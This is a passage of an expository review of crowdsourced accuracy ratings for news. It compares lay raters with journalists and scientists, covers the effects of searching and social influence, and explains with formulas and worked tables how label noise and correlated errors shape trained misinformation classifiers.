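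Crowds may also struggle to tell how false something is. Soprano describes lay raters who judged COVID-19 statements that PolitiFact had already rated. Their scores generally rose with PolitiFact's, whether the researchers used the mean, the median or the majority vote to combine them. But the combined scores barely differed between statements PolitiFact rated "False" and those it rated "Pants on Fire", its label for the most ridiculous falsehoods. This would be a problem for a classifier that has to pick out the worst cases, but not for one that only has to separate true from false.

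### Who is in the crowd

Allen and colleagues found that some lay raters agreed with fact-checkers much more than others did. Agreement was higher among Democrats than Republicans, among people who knew more about politics, and among people who scored well on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures the tendency to think a problem through instead of trusting one's first intuition.

Removing the weaker half of the raters by any of these measures did not significantly improve a crowd of 26, but it roughly halved the number of raters needed to match the fact-checkers' average correlation with each other (0.62).

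One explanation is that the better raters have about half the noise variance of the other raters but the same group offset. Half as many of them would then be enough to reach any given accuracy, but selecting them would improve a large crowd's accuracy only a little, if at all. The tests don't rule out a small improvement.

Godel and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their best machine-learning methods reached 68% with either 25 ordinary people or ten people with high political knowledge.

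Education looks like a less useful criterion. According to a news release on EurekAlert!, *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 256,337 judgements by 11,561 Americans, found that education had no significant effect on how well people told true news from false.

Although Democrats agree more with fact-checkers, a crowd of Democrats did not do significantly better than a politically balanced one. Selecting raters by party would also give up that balance, which is one of the main attractions of a crowd. Allen and colleagues similarly chose not to pay raters for matching the fact-checkers, because a crowd with that incentive would be open to the same accusations of liberal bias as the fact-checkers.

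Pfänder and Altay's results help explain why politically balanced crowds work. People were about equally good at telling true from false in news that suited their party and news that didn't, but they gave all news that favoured the other side lower ratings. In a balanced crowd, half the raters mark down each partisan story, whichever side it favours. If both parties mark stories down by about the same amount, the average ratings of all partisan stories fall equally and their ranking doesn't change. A one-sided crowd would mark down the other side's stories, bringing the ratings of the true ones closer to those of its own side's false ones.

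### Journalists or scientists as the yardstick

All these comparisons treat journalists or fact-checkers as the experts. Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, used both journalists and climate scientists as experts, and got different results with each. Three journalists and three climate scientists rated the credibility of 50 popular articles about climate and the environment on a five-point scale. The lay raters were 26 freelancers from Upwork. A second crowd was made up of 49 students, who were not entirely lay people because most came from journalism and media schools.

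The lay and expert raters in this study read the same full articles and answered the same question about credibility. This makes the study a better test of expertise than the one by Allen and colleagues, in which the experts also did far more research than the lay raters.

The average rating from 15 crowd raters correlated at about 0.87 with the journalists' average but only about 0.72 with the scientists'. The students and the freelancers gave nearly the same results. Using 25 raters did not bring the crowd any closer to the scientists, which is what one would expect if the remaining disagreement came from an offset the crowd members shared.

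Whether these figures are good again depends on what a single expert would have scored. Individual journalists had correlations of 0.77 to 0.80 with their two colleagues, and individual scientists 0.62 to 0.72. After the same adjustment for panel size as before, one more journalist would probably have a correlation of 0.81 to 0.85 with the average of all three, and one more scientist 0.72 to 0.77. These adjusted ranges allow for two ways Bhuiyan and colleagues may have calculated the original figures. The crowd therefore predicted the journalists' ratings slightly better than another journalist would have, but it predicted the scientists' ratings no better than another scientist would have, and perhaps a little worse.

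The journalists' ratings matched the climate scientists' only slightly better than the crowd's did. The journalists' average had a correlation of 0.77 with the scientists', compared with 0.72 for the crowd's, and with 50 articles a difference of that size could easily be chance. Asking three journalists instead of 15 lay raters would have done little to improve an estimate of what climate scientists think of an article.

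The experts' written comments suggest why the crowd sided with the journalists. The scientists concentrated on the accuracy of the claims and the evidence the article gave, while the journalists put more weight on the publication's reputation. Lay people can judge a newspaper's reputation fairly easily, but few can assess a claim about ocean chemistry.

The journalists gave high ratings to the 24 articles from politically centrist publications, but the scientists disagreed with them. On those articles, the crowd's ratings correlated significantly with the journalists' but not with the scientists'. If the scientists were right, the crowd and the journalists had probably made the same mistake of trusting the publications' reputations. In a study with only journalists as experts, the crowd's mistake would have counted as good judgement.

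The scientists aren't necessarily the better judges. Bhuiyan and colleagues suggest that journalists' criteria may suit a report of a press conference and scientists' criteria a report of a new finding. They deliberately chose a topic on which scientists largely agree. The study had only three experts of each kind, so one unusual person could have shifted the results. The scientist who agreed least with the others came from a different background, in social science and environmental studies.

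## Experiments that change what raters know and whether they are independent

Varying how much evidence lay raters see can help separate skill from effort. Resnick and colleagues varied both this and whether raters found the evidence separately. Other researchers have varied whether raters can see each other's answers. These experiments can show whether shared errors limit large crowds as much as the theory predicts.

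### Reading, searching and reviewing shared links

Resnick and colleagues analysed ratings of 368 articles from collections assembled by Allen's and Godel's teams. They randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to one of three tasks. One group opened each article and rated it from 1 ("not misleading at all") to 7 ("false or extremely misleading"). A second group searched the web before rating, and submitted their search terms and a link to the best evidence they found. A third group didn't search but reviewed up to four of the second group's links: the most popular among liberals, among moderates, among conservatives and overall. In each group, every article received 54 ratings, 18 each from liberals, moderates and conservatives.

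The four journalists also had to search for evidence. Each panel's score is the correlation between its average rating and a held-out journalist's ratings, averaged over all four journalists. A single journalist scored 0.65, a panel of two scored 0.70 and a panel of three scored 0.73.

| | Read only | Searched | Reviewed shared links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of one lay rater with one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
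| Agreement between individual lay raters (intraclass correlation) | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' averages | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Lay raters needed to match one journalist | 7.69 | 3.40 | 3.80 |
| Lay raters needed to match two journalists | more than 54 | 7.08 | 13.55 |
| Lay raters needed to match three journalists | more than 54 | 15.22 | more than 54 |

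A figure such as 7.69 means using eight raters for 69% of the articles and seven for the others.

Sixteen people who searched did better than three journalists, while 54 people who only read did not match two journalists. However, the differences in score are small. Three journalists score only 0.08 higher than one, and a lay panel's score rises very slowly after the first dozen or so raters, so a slight improvement in score can mean that a panel needs dozens fewer raters.

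The comparison with three journalists is also the least certain. When the researchers repeatedly drew new random samples of the articles, 18 searchers beat two journalists in every sample but beat three in only 66% of them. All 54 searchers beat three journalists in 97% of the samples.

Matching one journalist takes eight readers or four searchers, and either group costs $4, because the researchers offered 50 cents for a rating without research and $1 for a rating with it. Searching is worth paying for when a platform wants labels better than a single journalist's, which readers could barely provide however many were hired.

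### Why shared links served large panels worse

Individually, people who searched and people who reviewed shared links predicted a journalist's ratings equally well. As panels grew, the searchers pulled ahead, and with five raters per panel they did better in 98% of the samples.

A formula shows why. Suppose one lay rater's ratings have a correlation of $c$ with a journalist's, and any two lay raters' ratings have a correlation of $r$ with each other. The average of $n$ lay raters then has a correlation with the journalist of

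$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}}$$

As $n$ grows, the correlation approaches $c/\sqrt{r}$, so if $c$ stays the same, more agreement among the lay raters lowers this limit. From the figures in the table, the limit is about 0.71 for readers, 0.77 for searchers and 0.73 for link reviewers. The limit for link reviewers almost equals the score of three journalists, which fits the finding that even 54 link reviewers scored lower than the journalists.

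The link reviewers' extra agreement with each other did not bring them closer to the journalists, most likely because the few links they all saw misled them in the same way. Resnick and colleagues also suggest that the common links led to correlated errors. This is good evidence for the theory, because the shared links helped individuals as much as separate searches did, and the difference appeared mainly when the researchers averaged the ratings.

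The result is also a reason not to treat agreement between political opponents as proof of accuracy. Liberals and conservatives agreed most when they reviewed shared links, but large panels predicted journalists' judgments best when panel members searched separately. Research also didn't always increase agreement between the two sides. On political articles from Facebook's list, the correlation between their ratings was 0.69 for readers, 0.81 for searchers and 0.79 for link reviewers. On the articles from Godel's team it barely changed, at 0.83, 0.83 and 0.85.

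Searching helped conservative panels a great deal. About five or six conservatives who searched could match one journalist, while 18 who only read could not. But no panel of 18 conservatives matched two journalists, whereas seven liberals who searched matched three. Liberals therefore look like much better raters on this test, unless the journalists shared the liberals' bias.

### Limits of the experiment

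Searching was more work, and more people gave up or failed the qualifying test. About 28% of those assigned to search passed, compared with 41% of those assigned to read. The searchers who remained may have been more careful to begin with, which would exaggerate the benefit of searching. Such a difference in carefulness can't easily explain why link reviewers also beat readers, since 39% of link reviewers passed. It also doesn't explain the difference between searchers and link reviewers well, because more careful raters would normally agree more with each other, and the searchers agreed less.

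The journalists also searched, so some of the benefit of searching could come from leading the crowd to the same pages, whether or not those pages were right.

The articles' age is another limit, because a platform that needs labels within hours can't wait for follow-up reports.

### When searching raises belief in false news

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues reached a much less encouraging conclusion in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They ran five experiments with popular articles, using fact-checkers' verdicts as the answer key. Studies 1 and 5 compared people told to search with people given no such instruction. In the other three, the same people rated an article before and after searching.

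The table shows how searching changed the share of people who called an article true, in percentage points.

| Study | When people rated the articles | False or misleading articles | True articles from low-quality sources | True articles from mainstream sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within 48 hours | +5.7 | +10.5 | +4.5 |
| 2 | Within 48 hours | +7.1 | +8.1 | −2.4 |
| 3 | Three to six months later | +6.6 | +11.5 | no clear change |
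| 4 (COVID-19 stories) | Within 72 hours | +6.7 | +8.5 | no clear change |
| 5 | Within 72 hours | +10.7 | +23 | +9.1 |

In all five studies, searching made people more likely to believe false articles. In study 2, 17.6% of those who had correctly rejected a false article called it true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had believed it changed their answer to false. Some people might have changed their minds because they looked at the article again, but this can't explain the results of studies 1 and 5, in which each person rated an article only once.

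The fact-checkers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42. When the researchers kept only the false articles whose verdict didn't depend on one fact-checker, the effects were in the same direction, but some were no longer statistically significant.

The fifth study suggests that poor search results may be a cause. A browser extension recorded participants' Google results, and the researchers classified news sites by their scores from NewsGuard, a service that rates their reliability. Among people who searched for information about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable source, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. Belief in false articles rose among people who saw poor results but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. But people weren't randomly assigned their results, so this doesn't prove that the poor results changed their minds.

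Searches that reused an article's wording were more likely to return unreliable sources. About 9% of searches repeated the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned an unreliable source, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article described an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included "engineered", 63% returned unreliable results, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Reliable outlets had no reason to use the phrase, so searching for it led people to sites that repeated the story.

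### Reconciling the two results

The age of the articles probably can't explain most of the difference between Resnick's results and those of Aslett and colleagues, though it may matter for some stories. Resnick's raters judged older stories, but when Aslett and colleagues showed new participants the articles from study 2 several months later, in study 3, the effect was almost the same.

A better explanation is that the two teams measured different things. Aslett and colleagues emphasise how many people believed false articles, while Resnick and colleagues measured whether articles that journalists found more misleading also got worse ratings from the crowd. If searching makes people more willing to believe any article, it will raise belief in false news without changing how the articles rank.

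The table at least partly supports this explanation. In every study, searching raised belief in true articles from low-quality sources more than belief in false articles, so it seems to have helped people recognise which stories from dubious sites were true. But it also made false articles harder to tell apart from true mainstream ones, because belief in the mainstream articles rose less than belief in the false ones, or not at all. Searchers apparently relied less on a source's reputation and more on whether they could find the story elsewhere. Whether this improves or worsens the ranking overall depends on the mix of articles.

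The percentages in the paper imply that roughly a third of people believed the false articles before searching and about 40% did afterwards. A majority vote would still reject a typical false article, but one that 45% of people believed before searching might fool a majority afterwards.

Poor search results also do less damage to a crowd if its members see different ones. An unreliable page can mislead the whole crowd when everyone searches by pasting the headline, but it misleads only some members when they write their own search terms.

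The two teams' raters also differed. Resnick's raters had passed a short knowledge quiz and had to submit the best evidence they found, which may have encouraged them to compare sources. But effort alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the effect was largest in study 5, where the researchers enforced the instruction to search.

Searching sometimes does reduce belief in misinformation. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched online, and their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They were already sceptical, and reliable information about those claims may have been easier to find. A platform should therefore require separate searches but discourage people from pasting headlines, and test the procedure on the kinds of false stories it most needs to catch.

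### Seeing other people's answers

Even raters who start with different evidence may lose their independence if they see each other's answers. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, studied this with 144 participants in Zurich, divided into groups of 12. They asked six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006, and paid people for estimates close to the truth. Each person answered each question five times and, between rounds, saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing about the others' answers.

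The researchers summarized each group's guesses with the geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few enormous guesses. The correct number of murders was 198. The ordinary average of the first guesses was 838, but the geometric mean was 174.

When people could see others' estimates, their own moved closer together, but the group's estimate did not become clearly more accurate. The true answer was also more likely to lie near the edge of the group's range of estimates or outside it, yet participants grew more confident. Anyone using the group's advice could easily mistake this agreement for evidence that the estimate was accurate.

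The diversity prediction theorem implies that if the spread of estimates falls and the group's error stays about the same, the average individual error must fall. Seeing others' estimates therefore made participants individually more accurate but improved their collective estimate little or not at all. That helps someone who wants people to hold accurate beliefs, but not a developer who will average their answers.

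Other researchers doubt the finding that influence generally fails to improve the collective estimate. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) calls that finding surprising and cites a 2005 experiment in which people became more accurate after receiving statistics or arguments from others. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) argues that such conflicts arise because researchers expect communication to have one general effect, when the effect depends on who influences whom.

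Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, in which everyone sees the answers of the same number of people; a centralised network, in which one person's answer reaches far more people than anyone else's; or a control group. Becker (2018), in a dissertation with the same title, reports that social influence can make the average answer more accurate in decentralised networks, while the accuracy of a centralised group depends on the people at its centre.

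Exchanging estimates, with no other new information, can improve a group's average when the people who are most wrong are also the most willing to move. Suppose the correct rating is 3 and three people answer 2, 4 and 9, for an average of 5. If the first two are confident and keep their answers while the third moves halfway to the average, the answers become 2, 4 and 7, and the average falls to 4.3. If all three had moved the same fraction of the way towards the average, it would have stayed at 5. With a convincing hoax, exchanging estimates could make the average worse, because the people it has fooled may be the most confident.

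*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) shows that the best network also depends on the question. The paper reanalyses four experiments with 2,885 participants. When the first estimates included a few extremely high guesses, groups with more centralised influence tended to be more accurate, because influential members could keep the average from following the outliers. Without such guesses, decentralised influence worked better. Accuracy ratings on a seven-point scale can't contain enormous outliers, so decentralised influence probably suits them better too, although none of these experiments used such ratings.

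Political groups add another risk, since people who share a bias could reinforce it. *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, a later study that Becker worked on, found that crowds could remain wise despite partisan bias. According to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, social influence improved accuracy and reduced polarisation even in groups whose members all supported the same party. Becker cautions that the participants were motivated to be accurate. Social media users who want to help their side may behave differently.

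### Rating in sequence

People on social media usually see a post one after another, often with earlier reactions attached, rather than all answering independently and then revising. Stein, Frey and van de Rijt (2023), in *Realtime user ratings as a strategy for combatting misinformation*, recreated this with 4,000 Americans in 80 groups, each with 25 liberals and 25 conservatives. Everyone judged the same 20 short political messages as true or false. The true messages summarised published research findings, and the false ones reversed such findings.

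In 20 groups, people answered without seeing other answers. In the other 60, each person saw how many earlier members had chosen "true" and "false". In 20 of these 60 groups, which the researchers call integrated, liberals and conservatives took turns. In the remaining 40, the segregated groups, all the members from one side answered before anyone from the other. This order imitates the way a post spreads among sympathetic users before it reaches their opponents.

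People in integrated groups were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 64.0% for people who answered independently. Accuracy improved on both true and false messages. In segregated groups, when the side that a message favoured went first, accuracy rose on true messages and fell on false ones. The rise was six points for liberal messages and nine for conservative ones. The fall was from about 50% to 42% for liberal messages and from about 61% to 56% for conservative ones.

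The drop in accuracy on false messages applies only to those that had fooled most members of the favoured side in the independent groups. The researchers chose these messages because their model predicted that early ratings would mislead later raters on them. This tests the model fairly, but it doesn't show that segregation makes people worse at judging false messages in general.

In that model, each rater has a probability $d$ of being wrong when judging alone. The earlier ratings produce a signal $r$, which runs from −1 if they were all wrong to 1 if they were all right, and $s$ is the strength of its influence. The probability that the next rater is right is

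$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{d}{1-d}\,e^{-sr}}$$

Stein and colleagues used an influence strength of 2.35 in their simulations. At that strength, a rater who would be right 55% of the time alone is right 93% of the time after seeing one correct earlier answer, and 10% of the time after seeing one wrong answer. Early raters therefore have far more influence than later ones, much like the central person in a centralised network. The evidence supports the model's details less strongly than its main predictions, since accuracy mostly did not drift up or down within the sequence as the researchers had expected.

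The experiment measured how often individuals were right, not how often a crowd label would be right. In the model, the two can move in opposite directions. If five raters who are each right 55% of the time judge an item independently, their majority is right 59% of the time. If they instead answer in sequence and see the earlier answers, the average rater's accuracy rises to 56%, but the majority's accuracy falls to 56%. Raters gain from copying good answers, but their votes then contain less new information.

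A platform could get both benefits by hiding the running total from the people whose ratings it uses as labels and showing it to everyone else. For segregated communities, Stein and colleagues suggest either weighting ratings by users' politics or waiting to show a total until a diverse group has contributed. Both methods require the platform to know or infer its users' politics, and waiting would lose some of the speed that makes live ratings attractive.

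### Raters who consult the same language model

All these participants gave their answers before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Lay raters who are now told to search for evidence may ask a language model instead. If many of them ask the same model, some of the crowd's seemingly independent ratings could repeat a single judgement.

This would not necessarily make the crowd worse. Suppose a fraction $c$ of a very large crowd copies one model's rating, while the others judge for themselves. Let $b$ be the typical size of the lay raters' group offset and $m$ the typical size of the model's error. If these two errors are unrelated, the crowd's expected squared error is

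$$(1-c)^2b^2 + c^2m^2$$

If the people's error and the model's error are both 0.5, the crowd's expected squared error is 0.25 when nobody uses the model. It falls to 0.125 if half the raters copy the model, because the two sets of errors partly cancel. If everyone copies it, the error returns to 0.25, and the platform is paying many raters for one model's output. Copying doesn't help at any level when the model makes the same mistakes as the lay raters. This is most likely for false stories that have already spread widely online, since the model may find the same misleading pages that people do.

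Using several models helps only if their errors differ. If raters divide evenly among three equally accurate models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, the three are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent models, so using different brands does not guarantee independent advice.

Scoring a crowd against a held-out expert could hide the problem, because some professional fact-checkers also use AI to gather evidence. If the expert and the crowd rely on the same model, they will agree more even when the model is wrong. It would be useful to repeat the experiment by Resnick and colleagues with an added group of raters who consult a language model, provided that the journalists did not use one. If those raters agreed more with each other but no more with the journalists, the maximum agreement that large panels of them could reach with the journalists would be lower, as it was for the panels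 with shared links.

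## How errors in labels pass into a trained classifier

A classifier can be more accurate than the labels it learned from, because training averages over items as well as raters. One wrong label does little harm if hundreds of similar articles have correct ones. But the classifier can also be much less accurate than its labels. The share of wrong labels often matters less than whether the mistakes follow a pattern the classifier can learn.

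### Random errors

Researchers call errors in training labels "label noise". In the simplest case, every label has the same probability $e$ of being wrong, and $e$ is below one half. Let $p$ be the real chance that an article with certain features is true. Such an article gets the label "true" if it is true and the rater was right, or if it is false and the rater was wrong. The observed chance of a "true" label is therefore

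$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

When 30% of labels are wrong, articles with an 80% chance of being true are labeled "true" 62% of the time, and those with a 20% chance are labeled "true" 38% of the time. Articles with a 50% chance are labeled "true" half the time at any error rate. With enough data, a classifier trained on these labels will therefore draw the line between "true" and "false" in the same place as it would with perfect labels, and rank the articles in the same order.

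The formula also works for comparing whole classifiers. Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that a classifier's rate of disagreement with the noisy labels is $e$ plus $(1-2e)$ times its real error rate, so the classifier that best fits the noisy labels is also the most accurate. Angluin and Laird proposed this model of random errors in 1988.

Noise in the labels makes differences between classifiers harder to detect. If 30% of the labels are wrong, classifiers with true error rates of 10% and 20% will disagree with the labels 34% and 38% of the time, so a gap of ten points shrinks to four. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as much data, so the number of labels needed grows in proportion to $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong. The factor $1-2e$ is 0.8 for labels with 10% errors and 0.4 for labels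 with 30%, so it takes about four of the worse labels to provide the same signal as one of the better ones.

A perfect label provides only as much signal as 6.25 labels with a 30% error rate, so lay ratings are a bargain at typical prices. Allen and colleagues paid about nine cents for each lay rating. A fact-checker who earned $30 an hour and spent half an hour on each article would cost $15 per label, or about 170 times as much. At these prices, lay raters who were right just 53% of the time would provide as much signal per dollar as a fact-checker who was right 90% of the time. This result is hard to believe, and the most doubtful assumption behind it is that lay raters' errors are random.

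A large neural network can memorise every wrong label in its training data, but Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain networks still reach the best possible accuracy, given enough data. They also trained networks on images of digits and everyday objects after changing many labels at random. Accuracy fell slowly until the share of wrong labels approached the theoretical limit, which is 50% with two categories and 90% with ten.

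### Errors that lean one way

Raters may make more mistakes on false articles than on true ones. If $a$ is the error rate on true articles and $b$ the rate on false ones, the observed chance of a "true" label becomes

$$q = b + (1-a-b)\,p$$

As long as $a$ and $b$ add up to less than 1, $q$ still rises with $p$, so the classifier ranks articles correctly, but the cut-off moves. With errors on 10% of true articles and 30% of false ones, $q$ reaches one half when $p$ is only one third, so the classifier will pass some articles that are probably false. This classifier's error rate can be up to twice the best achievable one, by a formula that Priebe and colleagues quote.

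The generous raters from the earlier example call 90% of true items and 70% of false items "accurate", so $q$ never drops below 0.7 and the classifier labels everything true. The developer can fix this by raising the cut-off, just as a platform can require 25 "accurate" votes out of 30.

### Errors that follow a feature

Suppose lay raters distrust publishers they haven't heard of. A developer has 1,000 articles, half from familiar publishers and half from unfamiliar ones, and 80% of each half are true. The raters mislabel 10% of the articles from familiar publishers. Among articles from unfamiliar publishers, they accept 10% of the false ones and reject 60% of the true ones. For simplicity, the classifier's only input is whether the publisher is familiar.

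| | Familiar publishers | Unfamiliar publishers | All articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that are true | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Articles with the label "true" | 74% | 34% | 54% |
| Labels that are right | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Classifier's verdict | always "true" | always "false" | |
| Classifier's accuracy | 80% | 20% | 50% |

The labels are 70% right but the classifier is only 50% right, because raters tend to distrust unfamiliar publishers and the classifier has learned to do so as a rule. If the same 30% of errors had been spread at random, the classifier would have called every article true and been right 80% of the time. Training on more articles would not help, because unfamiliar publishers would still get the label "true" only 34% of the time. Using more raters per article would make things worse, because most raters reject true articles from these publishers.

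*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) distinguishes four patterns of label error by what the error rate depends on. The table shows how each pattern affects a classifier trained on plenty of data. The results in the first and third rows hold if raters are right more than half the time, and those in the second hold if the two error rates add up to less than 1.

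| What the error rate depends on | Cut-off between "true" and "false" | Ranking of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stays put | Stays the same |
| Whether the article is true | Moves | Stays the same |
| The article's features | Stays put | Can change |
| Both | Can move | Can change |

As an example of the third row, suppose an article from a familiar publisher has a 60% chance of being true and raters err on 10% of such articles, while one from an unfamiliar publisher has an 80% chance and raters err on 40%. Raters would then label the first article "true" 58% of the time and the second 56% of the time. The classifier labels both articles true, but ranks the first higher even though it is less likely to be true.

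Human errors probably belong in the last two rows more often than in the first. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) generated label errors that depended on each item's features, and these resembled human errors more closely than random flips did. Existing methods for handling bad labels also behaved differently on these errors than on random flips, so a method that works on random flips may fail on real crowd labels.

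Deliberate errors can be even worse. Diochnos presents a proof by Kearns and Li about an attacker who supplies some of the training examples, choosing both the items and their labels. Suppose one type of article makes up 5% of the honest examples. If the attacker submits an equal number of articles of that type with the opposite label, the classifier cannot learn which label is right. The attacker needs to control only about 4.8% of all the examples to do this. An attacker who can change labels only on randomly chosen items is much less dangerous, which is a good reason for a platform to assign items to raters instead of letting them choose.

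### Estimating reliability without an answer key

A developer who knew which raters were unreliable could give their labels less weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating rater reliability that is still the usual starting point. According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), the method estimates the true labels and each rater's reliability together, which separates a rater's systematic bias from random error.

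The table shows five raters' verdicts on eight articles (T for true, F for false).

| Article | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | T | F | T | F | T |
| 2 | T | T | T | F | T | T |
| 3 | F | F | F | F | T | F |
| 4 | T | T | F | F | T | T |
| 5 | F | F | F | F | T | F |
| 6 | F | F | T | F | F | F |
| 7 | T | T | T | F | F | T |
| 8 | F | F | T | T | T | T |

The method first treats the majority verdicts as correct. A and B each match the majority on seven of the eight articles, C and D on five, and E on four.

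The method then uses these scores to judge the articles again. A vote from A or B counts as odds of 7 to 1, a vote from C or D counts as 5 to 3, and a vote from E has no effect. On article 8, A and B together give odds of 49 to 1 for "false", while C and D give about 2.8 to 1 for "true". Dividing the first odds by the second gives about 18 to 1 for "false", so the method overturns the majority and labels the article "false" with 95% confidence.

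Next, it scores the raters against the revised probabilities. A and B rise to about 97%, C and D drop to 51%, and E drops to 38%, which means that E's votes now count as evidence for the opposite answer. The method repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing. (The full version estimates separate error rates for true and false articles, and also the proportion of articles that are true.)

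This is an excellent result if A and B judged carefully and separately, but the votes would look exactly the same if both had copied their answers from one unreliable website. Much of their apparent reliability comes from having two votes. Counted as a single rater, they would tie with the others on articles 1, 4 and 7 and lose three to one on article 8.

The method, like weighting raters by how often they agree with the majority, is reliable only if raters' errors are independent. It also can't correct the errors of the raters who distrust unfamiliar publishers, because models of this type usually assume that a rater's error rate is the same for all items in a category (*Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification*, 2021).

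A few items with known answers help, because they provide a check that doesn't depend on agreement. In *Identifying Fake News from Twitter Sharing Data*, Agrawal, de Alfaro and colleagues (2019) used a related algorithm that treats sharing an article as a vote for it. The algorithm starts from articles with known labels, estimates how reliable each user is, and uses those estimates to calculate how likely each new article is to be fake. The starting labels must be sound, and the next experiments show how difficult that is.

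### More items or more labels per item

With a fixed budget, a developer can label many articles once or fewer articles several times. If errors are random and new articles cost nothing, labelling each one once is better. The classifier already averages over similar articles, so it gains more from a new article than from a second label on an old one. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares the two approaches mathematically and shows that they need nearly the same total number of labels, though repeated labelling with majority voting needs slightly more.

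But new articles cost money, because somebody has to find them, remove those that make no factual claim, and collect replies or other features. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis argued in 2008 that repeated labelling can be worthwhile when labels are noisy and items are not free. The table illustrates this with a budget that would buy 6,000 labels and raters who are wrong 30% of the time. It uses the $1/(1-2e)^2$ rule to convert each plan into an equivalent number of perfect labels.

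| Labels per article | Error rate of the majority | Perfect-label equivalent if articles are free | If preparing an article costs as much as five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 960 | 160 |
| 3 | 22% | 645 | 242 |
| 5 | 16% | 545 | 272 |
| 7 | 13% | 480 | 280 |
| 9 | 10% | 429 | 276 |

In the last column, seven labels per article is best, but five to nine is nearly as good. When raters share errors, extra labels on the same article help less than the table indicates.

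The best number of ratings per item also depends on what the labels are for. In *Fake News Detection via Wisdom of Synthetic & Representative Crowds*, t'Serstevens, Cerina and Piccillo (2024) could afford about 40,000 ratings of tweets about COVID-19. They chose 5,513 tweets, with an average of 7.73 ratings each, because earlier work suggested that the benefit of extra ratings diminishes after five. That makes sense for a study that needs a decent score for each tweet, but more tweets with fewer ratings each might have been better for training a classifier alone.

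A developer can also keep the individual labels instead of combining them. Resnick and colleagues describe 2022 work in which Davani and others trained one model to predict each rater's answers separately. The model did as well as or better than models trained on majority votes, and its uncertainty tended to be higher on items that raters disagreed about.

### Classifiers trained on different labels

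In the best-known early comparison, published in 2008, Snow and colleagues collected Mechanical Turk labels for several language tasks. They found that, for recognising emotion in headlines, training on these labels could be as effective as training on experts' labels. In 2016, however, Waseem found that classifiers for hate speech on Twitter did better when trained on experts' labels. Amateurs were more likely than experts to call a tweet hateful.

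These results are compatible. Most people can tell whether a headline is sad, and they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Recognising hate speech requires applying a definition, and amateurs who misunderstand it may all mislabel the same kinds of tweets. Judging accuracy seems closer to recognising hate speech, because raters can share mistaken beliefs about the facts and the sources.

Experiments on misinformation have more often compared careful labels with very crude ones. In *Collecting a Large Scale Dataset for Classifying Fake News Tweets*, Helmstetter and Paulheim (2021) labelled 401,414 tweets by source alone, calling every tweet from 65 untrustworthy accounts fake and every tweet from 46 trustworthy accounts real. In a sample from the untrustworthy accounts, only 15% of the tweets were fake news, while 40% were real news and most of the rest were not news or unclear.

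They tested the resulting classifiers on 232 other tweets. PolitiFact had judged half of them fake, and the other half were similar tweets from the trustworthy accounts. For comparison, they also trained classifiers on part of this small set and tested them on the rest. The table gives the best F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine the share of flagged tweets that are fake with the share of fake tweets that the classifier flags.

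| Training data | Using only the tweet | Using the tweet and its account |
|---|---|---|
| 401,414 tweets labelled by source | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| The small, carefully labelled set | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| The small set, with text features learned from the large one | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Classifiers trained on the crude labels did about as well as those trained on the careful ones, and combining the two kinds of labels worked best. One reason is that real stories usually appeared in tweets from both trustworthy and untrustworthy accounts. If eight trustworthy accounts and two untrustworthy ones tweet the same story, the classifier learns that it is probably real.

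But the scores in the last column probably overstate how well the source labels work. The 116 real tweets in the test came from accounts whose other tweets were in the large training set, while the fake ones came from accounts that were not in that set. A classifier with information about accounts could score well by recognising the trustworthy ones. Nobody had fact-checked those 116 tweets individually, so half the test labels relied on the same assumption as the training labels.

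Agrawal and colleagues used lists of unreliable websites to label 5.5 million articles, and warn that their algorithms might "simply learn the sites". They therefore removed the sites' names from the text and tested whether an algorithm trained with one list could recognise articles from sites that appeared only on another. It flagged most of them, and misclassified about 1% or less of the news from mainstream sites. This shows that the algorithm learned more than a list of names, but it may have learned which users share links to dubious sites, which would not help it detect a false story from a respected newspaper.

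### Language models as labellers

Many developers now use language models instead of crowds or experts to label posts. *MMMMM* (2026), a study of misinformation in many languages, did so because experts are slow and expensive and few crowd workers have the necessary language skills and background knowledge.

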